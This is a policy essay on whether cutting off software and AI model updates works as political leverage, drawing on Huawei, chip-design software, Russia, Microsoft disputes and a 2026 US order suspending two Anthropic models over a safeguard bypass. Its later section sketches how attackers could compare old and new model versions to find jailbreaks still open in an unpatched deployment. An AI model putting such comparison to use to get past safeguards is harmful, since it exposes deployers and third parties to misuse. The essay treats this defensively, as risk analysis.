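On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, on its Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, and Commerce said it would normally refuse one. Huawei issued its own updates, but they depended partly on American companies such as Google, whose Android system ran on Huawei's phones.

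Commerce made an exception four days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed four kinds of dealings with Huawei for 90 days:

- supporting existing networks, including with software updates and patches, under contracts signed by 16 May
- supporting Huawei phones that were on sale by that date, again including updates
- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products
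- working with Huawei in the bodies that set 5G standards.

The licence was meant mainly to help Huawei's customers, some of them American. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said it would let operations continue "for existing Huawei mobile phone users and rural broadband networks" (US Department of Commerce, 2019). The Bureau had made a similar exception in July 2018 for ZTE, another Chinese telecom company, while an order cutting it off from American suppliers was still in force.

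The Bureau soon had to define what counted as an update. Its August 2019 revision (Federal Register, 2019) allowed bug fixes, security patches and other necessary updates only if they did not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original software or equipment. A similar rule for AI would clearly allow a retrained safety classifier, but it might not allow a new model that resists jailbreaks better and is also more capable. Nearly every repair to an isolated deployment like Claude Gov comes as part of such a model.

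The Bureau renewed the licence several times and in March 2020 asked the public whether to keep it. All thirteen companies and trade associations that replied wanted it to continue. One warned that leaving Huawei unable to supply security updates to millions of customers "would create an enormous gap in security". Twelve individual or anonymous commenters were hostile to Huawei and wanted the licence ended at once.

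In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security let the licence expire. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) explained that the licence had only been meant to give people time to switch to other suppliers. The Bureau made permanent only the permission for security research and the disclosure of flaws. From then on an American company could freely warn Huawei about a flaw, but needed a licence to send it any unpublished software that would help fix it.

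The change was probably larger in law than in practice. Software that anyone can download is mostly outside the export rules, so Huawei could keep using the public parts of Android and their security fixes. There seems to be no documented case of a Huawei phone or network missing a patch because the licence had expired.

No one offered Huawei the patches in return for a concession. The official reasons for the listing were national security and an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking American law. A week after the listing, President Trump said Huawei might become part of a trade deal with China, which made the listing look negotiable. But he was talking about Huawei's access to American technology as a whole, and the company stayed on the list.

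### The cost to British networks

Britain had used Huawei equipment for years and had a system for managing the risk. Since 2010 a laboratory in Banbury, owned by Huawei but directed by British officials, had examined the company's products for weaknesses. In January 2020 the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised that British networks could keep using a limited amount of Huawei equipment.

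On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that other companies made for it anywhere in the world using certain American technology or tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that this would make new Huawei equipment much harder to trust.

One problem was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around generic processors, or build new processors with tools that contained no American technology. The NCSC already had a low opinion of Huawei's software engineering and did not think the company could make such changes quickly without creating new faults.

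The other was the laboratory, which was also on the Entity List because it was legally part of Huawei's British business. Huawei might therefore no longer be allowed to send it equipment, designs or code to examine. American officials regarded Huawei equipment as a security threat, but their rule could prevent British officials from checking it.

The NCSC said that the new American rule did not affect support for existing Huawei equipment, though its finding is sometimes described as if the United States had cut off security patches to British networks. Huawei and the operators did not think they needed the temporary licence, although the NCSC had been unable to verify a related assurance. The NCSC worried that a tougher American order, like the one against ZTE, could later stop Huawei from supporting equipment that was already running. It therefore recommended that Britain develop its own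 ability to repair Huawei equipment, and that operators who relied on Huawei to run their networks prepare to replace it at short notice.

The NCSC also considered having all Huawei equipment removed quickly, but decided this would be more dangerous than keeping it. Replacing so much of the country's networks at once would have risked failures and left operators almost no capacity to improve their defences against ordinary attacks.

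On 14 July 2020 the British government banned new Huawei equipment in 5G networks from the end of that year and told operators to remove existing Huawei equipment from them by the end of 2027, Baker McKenzie reported. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that that year's decisions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

A dispute between the United States and a Chinese company harmed British operators and their customers. The United States had long pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, and it got that result. But it never offered to lift the chip rule if Britain complied, and no British concession could have restored Huawei's supply of chips. Similarly, if the United States restricted a Chinese AI developer, a ministry in a third country that used the developer's models might have to wait longer for repairs, or stop getting them, despite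 having no part in the dispute.

### Chip-design software in 2025

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out and checks billions of components. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. Chinese state media put their combined share of the Chinese market at over 70 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025).

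In late May 2025 the Commerce Department sent each of them an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export this software to China. Such letters usually name particular customers, but these covered every customer in the country.

The letters covered updates. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) advised that software already installed in China was unaffected but that "updates, patches and other services" were prohibited. A Chinese chip designer could therefore keep using the version it had, but without fixes for any faults in it.

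The companies acted at slightly different speeds. A source at a Chinese design company said that by 29 May it could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, a Siemens program for checking designs, but could still download Synopsys's (Caixin, *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads*, 2025). Synopsys (2025) said it received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts. The next day it told its staff in China to stop sales and services, and it closed its online support site to Chinese customers. The ban also covered people working in China for foreign companies.

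In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, and each then accused the other of breaking it. The United States then sent the software letters and restricted exports of jet engines and ethane, a gas used to make plastics.

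On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced a new agreement with China. "They're going to deliver rare earths to us," he said, and once they did, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (quoted by Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025), in *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*). He said these countermeasures included chip software. China's commerce ministry said it would review and approve export applications for controlled items, and the United States would cancel its restrictions (S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025)).

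Commerce lifted the software restrictions on 2 July, and all three companies said they were restoring access (Oman Observer, *US lifts curbs for chip design software*, 2025). Hemmelgarn confirmed that Siemens had resumed sales and support (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). Chinese customers had been cut off for five to six weeks, depending on the supplier.

Ministers rarely state such a condition so openly, though HSF Kramer noted at the time that American officials had not formally confirmed the terms on export controls. Commerce had given a different legal reason for the letters, telling Cadence that the software posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China. That risk can hardly have disappeared in six weeks, so it probably mattered less than the rare earths.

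It is less clear who was putting pressure on whom. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials defended the deal as necessary to get magnets that car makers and defence companies badly needed. China had withheld the magnets first, and the United States may have created the software restriction partly to have something to trade away. Because the United States traded several restrictions at once, nobody can tell how much China cared about the software, let alone the patches for it.

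No security problems in China seem to have come to light from those weeks. This is unsurprising because design software normally runs on a company's internal network, where a missing patch is more likely to cause a design error than to endanger the public. The case is therefore good evidence that a government will bargain with a restriction that stops updates, but it offers little evidence about safety updates in particular.

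In October 2025, after China announced tougher controls on minerals, Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs and export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November, Reuters reported. He did not define the term, which could easily have included AI models and their updates. The two sides made another truce before the deadline, and the software controls never took effect. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, and the United States dropped the tariff (Fortune, 2025).

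Chip-design software is becoming a form of AI. On 30 September 2026 Synopsys announced that it and OpenAI would build a model called GPT-Synopsys to automate much of the design process. A Synopsys executive then said the company was looking for Chinese AI laboratories to help it make similar tools for China, despite tighter American export controls (凤凰网's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia). If Synopsys makes such a tool with a Chinese laboratory, another letter like those of 2025 could still stop Synopsys's own updates, but the laboratory could keep repairing the model.

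### Software withdrawal from Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western technology companies left Russia or reduced their business there, some to comply with sanctions and others under public pressure. In March, President Zelenskyy publicly asked Microsoft, Oracle and SAP to stop supporting their products in Russia, adding "stop the war!" (Digital Watch). Oracle had already suspended its operations there. SAP stopped new sales and later wound down its support, and the network equipment makers Cisco and Fortinet also withdrew.

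Access to updates varied by company, and sometimes by month. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia but said it would honour existing contracts. In June 2022 people there could not download the Windows 10 and 11 installation files from Microsoft's website unless they disguised their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Microsoft had not said whether this was deliberate when TechCentral.ie published *Microsoft reportedly blocks Russian Windows 10 and Windows 11 downloads* (2022). The files were for new installations. Tyson pointed out in *Microsoft Disables Windows 10 and 11 Downloads in Russia* that the promise to existing customers applied more naturally to updates for copies they already had.

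Intel stopped Russian users from downloading its software, including drivers, for a time and then restored access. It told the website Tom's Hardware that driver updates were part of its warranty obligations. The same report, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that Microsoft had quietly turned automatic Windows 11 updates back on for Russian users, which suggests that it had turned them off at some point. Russia had made no concession to either company or to any government. Intel seems to have restored access because it decided that it owed the updates to people who had bought its products.

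Governments later made the rules stricter. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business management and design software to Russian companies and state bodies, and Microsoft told corporate customers that it would end some cloud services the following March. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for similar software and its updates. These sanctions were meant to weaken Russia and push it to end the war, but no government appears to have said what Russia would have to do to get the updates back.

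Russian authorities were at least as worried about receiving Western updates as about losing them. In March 2022 the state's cyber incident centre advised organisations to turn off automatic updates, in case a supplier or hacker used one for sabotage. The fear was reasonable, because that month a programmer protesting against the war altered a widely used open-source package so that it overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled, told its customers to delay updating their software (Gordon, 2022, *Russia’s largest bank tells its clients to delay downloading software updates*). Later that year, the regulator responsible for protecting state information systems published a method for testing security updates before installing them.

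So some Russian organisations went without fixes they could have had. The same could happen with AI. A government that suspects a hostile supplier of poisoning its updates may stop installing them, and it would then lose nothing more if the supplier stopped sending them.

The government also ordered a move to Russian software. A presidential decree at the end of March 2022 tightened the rules on foreign software in critical infrastructure (DLA Piper's *Sweeping New Rules for Foreign Software and Technology in Official Procurement* (2022)). Many state-linked organisations could no longer buy such software without official approval, and from January 2025 they could not use it there at all (goszakupki.tatarstan.ru's *According to Law No. 223-FZ, it is impossible to purchase foreign software* (2022)).

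Western products remain in use in Russia. In May 2026 Russia's National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents issued a bulletin that listed serious new flaws in Cisco and Fortinet products and noted that updates existed for several of them. The Centre would have little reason to issue such warnings if nobody in Russia still used the products. Many users are probably private companies outside the ban, and some presumably get the updates through foreign intermediaries.

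Nobody appears to have measured how much the lost support harmed Russian security. An increase in break-ins would be hard to attribute to the lost support, because the war itself brought many more attacks on Russian networks, some organisations found other ways to get patches, and others refused patches on official advice.

### Three disputes over Microsoft in 2025

People often cite three 2025 disputes involving Microsoft as evidence that an American company can switch off a foreign institution. In two of them a customer lost a service, and the third concerned early information about software flaws. Microsoft did not withhold a security update from its ordinary customers in any of them.

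In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, since one person lost an account while the institution kept its service. The main dispute is whether Microsoft's staff or the court's own administrators closed the account, and the statements don't resolve it. If the court closed the account, Microsoft did not cut anyone off, although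 the sanctions would still have been the reason.

The court's other staff continued to use Microsoft's software with all its updates. In December 2025 a US official said that the United States might sanction the whole court unless it dropped its investigation of Israeli leaders and met two other demands. That would be a clear political condition, but the sanctions would likely cut off the entire institution's access. The court had by then decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Microsoft has made European governments several promises about continuity of service.

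On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns just under half the shares. Four days later Nayara's employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, Microsoft's email and messaging services. Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data even though it had paid for its licences.

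Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going. By 30 July it had restored the service, and Nayara withdrew its case. The EU had not lifted the sanctions, so Microsoft either concluded that they did not require a cut-off or found a lawful way to continue. The episode lasted about a week. Nayara lost its email, but it was not left running an old version of a hosted service while other customers could get theirs repaired.

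**Early details of flaws.** Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that members can prepare their own software to detect attacks. Some members used to receive proof-of-concept code, which shows how to exploit a flaw. This code helps a defender recognise an attack, but it would also help an attacker.

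In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state. The attacks began soon after Microsoft had briefed members of the programme on the flaws and just before it published its first fixes, so it investigated whether a member had leaked the details. It has not publicly shown that one did, and China denied involvement in the attacks.

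Microsoft then stopped giving proof-of-concept code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies now get a general written description of each flaw at the same time as the fix. Microsoft told Bloomberg about the change in August and said it takes steps to prevent misuse of what it shares. It had some reason for concern, since it expelled a Chinese company from the programme in 2012 for leaking.

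Chinese customers still get Microsoft's fixes on the same day as everyone else, but those who rely on a Chinese security company may have weaker protection in the first hours or days after a flaw becomes public, until they install the fix. Microsoft wanted to keep dangerous information from the Chinese government and did not ask it for anything. AI companies face the same choice over jailbreaks, because a detailed warning to a foreign ministry may also teach someone there how to attack other people's models.

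### Which cases were withholding

| Case | What stopped | Did the customer's system keep running? | Political demand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2019–2020 | American supply to Huawei, with patches exempt until August 2020 | Yes | None tied to patches | The exemption lapsed, except for warnings about flaws |
| British networks, 2020 | Supply of new Huawei equipment that the laboratory could check | Yes, with continued support | None that would have restored supply | Britain ordered the removal of Huawei from 5G |
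| Chip-design software, 2025 | Sales, support and updates to China | Yes | Release of rare earths | Both governments eased their restrictions |
| Russia, from 2022 | Sales and support, and some updates | Mostly | End the war, without specific terms | Some companies restored updates, while governments added sanctions |
| The prosecutor's email, 2025 | One person's account | The court's did | Hostility to the court's investigations, with explicit demands later | The court chose other software |
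| Nayara, 2025 | Hosted email and messaging | No | None made of Nayara | Microsoft restored the service |
| Early flaw details, 2025 | Proof-of-concept code | Yes | None | The restriction remained |

Chip-design software comes closest to meeting all four tests. Chinese customers could not download updates that customers elsewhere still could, their installed programs kept running, and Lutnick said what would end the restriction. The main uncertainty is whether any fix that a Chinese customer needed came out during those weeks. Even here, Commerce wanted to stop the sale of the software, and updates were blocked as a side effect because a patch legally counts as software.

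Intel's block on driver downloads in Russia was withholding in the ordinary sense, because its customers there still had working computers and people in other countries still received the drivers. It was not leverage, because Intel demanded nothing and ended the block on its own. The court and Nayara lost access to their email, so those cases were access cut-offs.

Only two of these cases involved a separate decision about fixes or warnings. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted Huawei's patches from a wider ban, then let most of the exemption lapse. Microsoft stopped sharing exploit code with Chinese companies but continued to send fixes to Chinese customers. Both had good reason to consider security carefully, and both kept at least one security channel open. Kaspersky would be a third example, but in that case the customers' own government stopped the updates.

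## Cases in which access to AI models was cut

The American order of June 2026 is the best-documented case of a government cutting off users' access to AI models. It arose from a flaw in a safeguard, which the government was pressing the supplier to fix; nobody was withholding a safety update. Allied countries also lost access, and some of their politicians concluded that Washington could use such cutoffs against them. Companies have also cut off customers in particular countries, mainly China, without being ordered to.

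### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

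Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

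On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter, which followed at 5:21 p.m., required a licence for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, to use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

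Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled on Tuesday. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not because Anthropic was still working with the government on which foreign partners could have it.

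### Two accounts of the trigger

Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that it had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

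Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

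Both sides agree that the bypass existed but disagree about how dangerous it was, and later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The company says that CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. This evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was too dismissive when officials first called. But 90 minutes is not long enough to train and test a classifier, so the company could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the models.

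The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. If so, a better classifier alone might not have restored access early. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also raised the possibility that the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

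### The terms for lifting the order

Lutnick's letter of 30 June said that Commerce had lifted the controls because Anthropic had made three commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

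The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let it test the fixes.

The episode was an access cut-off rather than a withheld safety update, because the fix did not exist on 12 June and no customer was running an unrepaired model after Anthropic shut the models down. Only Anthropic could meet the condition for restoring access. A ministry in Paris or Seoul could not train a classifier for Fable 5 or promise to report on Anthropic's users.

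The terms make future withholding somewhat easier. The US government will now hear about serious jailbreaks, and see the repairs, before most foreign customers do. It has no stated right to delay a repair, but a company that could lose its best models again at a few hours' notice might find it hard to refuse an informal request for a delay.

Such a request has some precedent. Several weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to end a global telecom company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly suspected the firm of having ties to China. Press accounts identified it as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. This was another cut-off, apparently meant to keep the model from the firm rather than to win a concession, since nobody has reported any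 condition for restoring access. But it shows that the US government can single out one customer in an allied country without publishing a rule.

### Whether the order slowed the repair

The order denied the models to some of the people who might have fixed the flaw. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed its models for their jobs. Those who were not US nationals lost access to both models for two weeks. After Commerce exempted them from the order for Mythos 5, they could study the underlying model again, but perhaps not the combination of model and classifiers that the Amazon researchers had bypassed.

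Nobody has publicly shown that this delayed the fix. Anthropic's account of the repair mentions no delay. The company would have had reason to complain about one, but by then it was also trying to improve its relations with the government. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch, so it probably had enough American staff to retrain one classifier. A smaller company, or one with most of its safety team abroad, might not have.

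The ban hindered outside testing more obviously. The British testers who had attacked Fable's safeguards before the launch were foreign nationals, so they would have needed a licence to test the new safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's new programme for reporting Fable jailbreaks could not begin until the model was available again.

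Any delay did little harm while the model was off, because nobody could use the bypass. A delay would matter much more if a government barred foreign staff from a model that stayed in use.

### The case that allies were the target

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but failed to get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quoted a source as saying there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Project Glasswing, then learned that it could no longer have access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that a small group of other participants kept their access, but could not establish how Anthropic had chosen them.

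French politicians from across the political spectrum treated the order as a warning. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a clear case of a kill switch. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, said it showed that AI was a matter of national sovereignty. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues against the view that Washington was singling out Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, which would have affected Americans too. When that failed, they used export control because it was the strongest legal tool immediately available. Export law distinguishes Americans from foreigners, so the order did too. In practice, the models became unavailable in the United States as well as in France. If Washington had wanted to target Europe, it would have been strange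 to cut off its own companies.

Christakis still thinks nationality was a poor test of danger. The order did nothing about an American criminal, while it shut out a French engineer defending a hospital. He also criticises the secrecy, the short deadline and the failure to consult allies.

His argument is convincing for the first two weeks. It is weaker from 26 June, when Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations but not for allied ones. Officials had told Britain that any relaxation would probably apply to everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, but the first one did not. On 2 July, after the formal controls had ended, the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos and was using an OpenAI security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

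Treating allies worse is leverage only if it comes with a demand, and nobody has reported one. Washington had an opportunity to make a demand of Britain during the weekend of lobbying. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led project to secure supplies of minerals and other materials for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances, but does not report that joining Pax Silica was a condition of access. If it was, the Europeans had met the condition and still did not have access.

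Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of a planned technology dialogue with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The remark suggests that the Commission thought Washington might later ask for changes to European AI rules, though it could also have been meant for voters at home.

### What became of the trusted partners

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 15–17 June, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models. Several delegations raised the idea with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, at the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). Supporters argued that sharing innovations among these partners would help stop China from catching up, according to The National's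 *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

President Emmanuel Macron told reporters he expected progress on access within weeks. He said opening it up was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, made much the same criticism in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), saying the order showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the government's programme for promoting AI exports.

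Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the leaders' lunch with AI executives on the last day produced nothing binding. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the lunch to propose an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI.

The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order invites developers to let the US government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets them. RUSI pointed out that the government sets the threshold for these models in secret. The phrase therefore describes both an American programme for deciding who gets new models early and the wider scheme that other G7 countries wanted.

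The American programme went ahead, and by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Officials finished the detailed rules by early August and reviewed them with selected companies, but did not publish them. It was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and the European Union declined to comment (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the rules "voluntary" in name only. Even American companies were unsure how the programme worked (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*).

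The rules were still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether they prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No country appears to have announced a trusted-partner agreement since then, so the plan discussed at Évian had probably not become a formal scheme by December 2026. Individual foreign organisations could still get access case by case.

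Secret criteria could help a government bargain privately, since it can demand a different concession from each ally. But they are a clumsy way to pressure allies in general, because allies cannot tell what concession would put them on the list.

### Suppliers that cut off countries themselves

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but Chinese developers reached them through intermediaries and connections that hid their location. In June 2024 the company warned developers that from 9 July it would block traffic from countries it did not support. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service for eligible Chinese customers would not change. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered incentives to developers who switched to their models.

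Anthropic already refused customers in China, but a Chinese company could still use Claude through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any company, wherever it operated, that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another place where Anthropic didn't offer Claude. The main reasons it gave were that such companies might have to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

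Both cases were denial, because neither company asked China to do anything. An excluded subsidiary could in principle regain access by finding new owners, but that condition concerns who controls the customer, not how its government behaves.

They also cut off access, because both companies host their models. A Chinese developer who got around the block would normally have used the same model, with the same current safeguards, as everyone else. Blocking a hosted service therefore tends to leave people with either the updated model or no access to it.

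News reports in mid-2026 described Chinese curbs on access to AI models as well. How much a curb resembles withholding depends on how the model reaches its users. Closing a hosted service to foreigners would be another cut-off. If Beijing instead told a developer to stop publishing weights, foreigners could keep running versions they had already downloaded, while customers in China moved to a repaired successor. That would meet the first three tests for withholding, and it would be leverage if Beijing set out conditions for resuming publication.

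### Whether anyone has withheld a fix

No supplier or government is publicly known to have withheld a safety fix from a country while the AI model stayed in use there. The June episode is closer to a counterexample, because Anthropic released the repaired Fable 5 to users worldwide on the same day, and the order had never applied to the older models that foreign customers kept using in the meantime.

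The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. In late June, at the government's request, the company released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Other customers had to stay on older models. GPT-5.6 resisted instructions hidden in outside documents better than at least some of those models, so the customers who had to wait went without a safety improvement in the meantime. But most American customers waited too, the general release came in July, and nobody asked a foreign government for anything. There is also no sign that OpenAI stopped repairing the older models.

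The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none have occurred, since a customer using a hosted model could easily miss a withheld classifier update. A government being pressured this way would know about it, but might keep quiet because attackers would learn from a public complaint that its models were running without a fix.

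## What happens to safety when updates stop

The fourth premise is that going without updates hurts a deployer soon and badly enough to matter in a political dispute. Nobody has documented an AI deployer losing updates this way, so nobody has measured the harm. The nearest evidence comes from tests of old AI models and from people who went without fixes for phones, Windows computers and aircraft.

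### How the harm arises

The most direct harm is that a known jailbreak keeps working. Even after other customers receive the fix, an attacker can still use the same prompt against a deployer that was denied it, for as long as the unpatched model stays in service.

Fixes sent to other customers can also help attackers find the flaws that remain in the cut-off customer's system. In ordinary software, attackers compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw it corrected. With an open-weight model, they could send the same prompts to the old and new versions and note which ones only the old version answers. A supplier's warning to its other customers may likewise help anyone who wants to attack the one it left out.

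A supplier that stops sending fixes may also stop sending warnings. It sees attacks on many customers and can tell each of them what to expect. Without those warnings, a ministry may keep trusting a safeguard that attackers already know how to beat.

The software that runs a model also goes out of date. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computers. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026) scanned the public internet daily for a year, until February 2026, for machines that let strangers use Ollama. On the last day they found 16,059. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and had a known flaw that can let an attacker run code on the machine. For five such flaws, the researchers identified unpatched machines and checked them again at the end of the study. Only 0.43 to 2.90 percent had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Between 30 and 65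 percent had disappeared from the scan, and the rest still ran an unpatched version.

Those fixes were free and public. People who leave such a machine open to the internet are probably more careless than a ministry, and some of the missing machines may have been upgraded and moved to a new address. Still, withholding a fix does no harm to a deployer who would never have installed it, so the threat is greatest for deployers who reliably install updates.

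A deployer that loses its updates may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Some of the damage falls on people outside the dispute, because a jailbroken model in one country can help someone break into computers in another, including the supplier's country.

### An example with numbers

Suppose attackers discover two serious jailbreaks in a model each month, and the supplier fixes each one after 14 days. These rates are invented, but they make it possible to compare a deployer that gets the fixes with one that does not. The average number of jailbreaks open at any time is the rate of discovery multiplied by how long each stays open:

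2 per month × 14/30.4 months ≈ 0.9

So about one is open on a typical day. If the fixes stop, 24 new ones accumulate over a year.

An attacker needs only one working vulnerability, so the chance that at least one is open may matter more than the total number open. If discoveries come at random, that chance is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the average number open.

| Time since fixes stopped | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
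|---|---|---|
| None (fixes still arriving) | 0.9 | 60% |
| 8 days | 1.4 | 76% |
| 6 weeks | 3.7 | 97% |
| 1 year | 24.9 | Nearly 100% |

The United States suspended military aid to Ukraine for about eight days in March 2025, and Chinese engineers went without updates to chip-design software for about six weeks that year. In the example, a deployer that receives fixes promptly still has an open jailbreak 60 percent of the time, so losing the fixes makes less difference than the rise from one to 24 published jailbreaks suggests. A skilled and patient attacker may hardly notice the change, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Unskilled attackers gain most, because 24 published methods are easier to find than one and probably cover more kinds of misuse.

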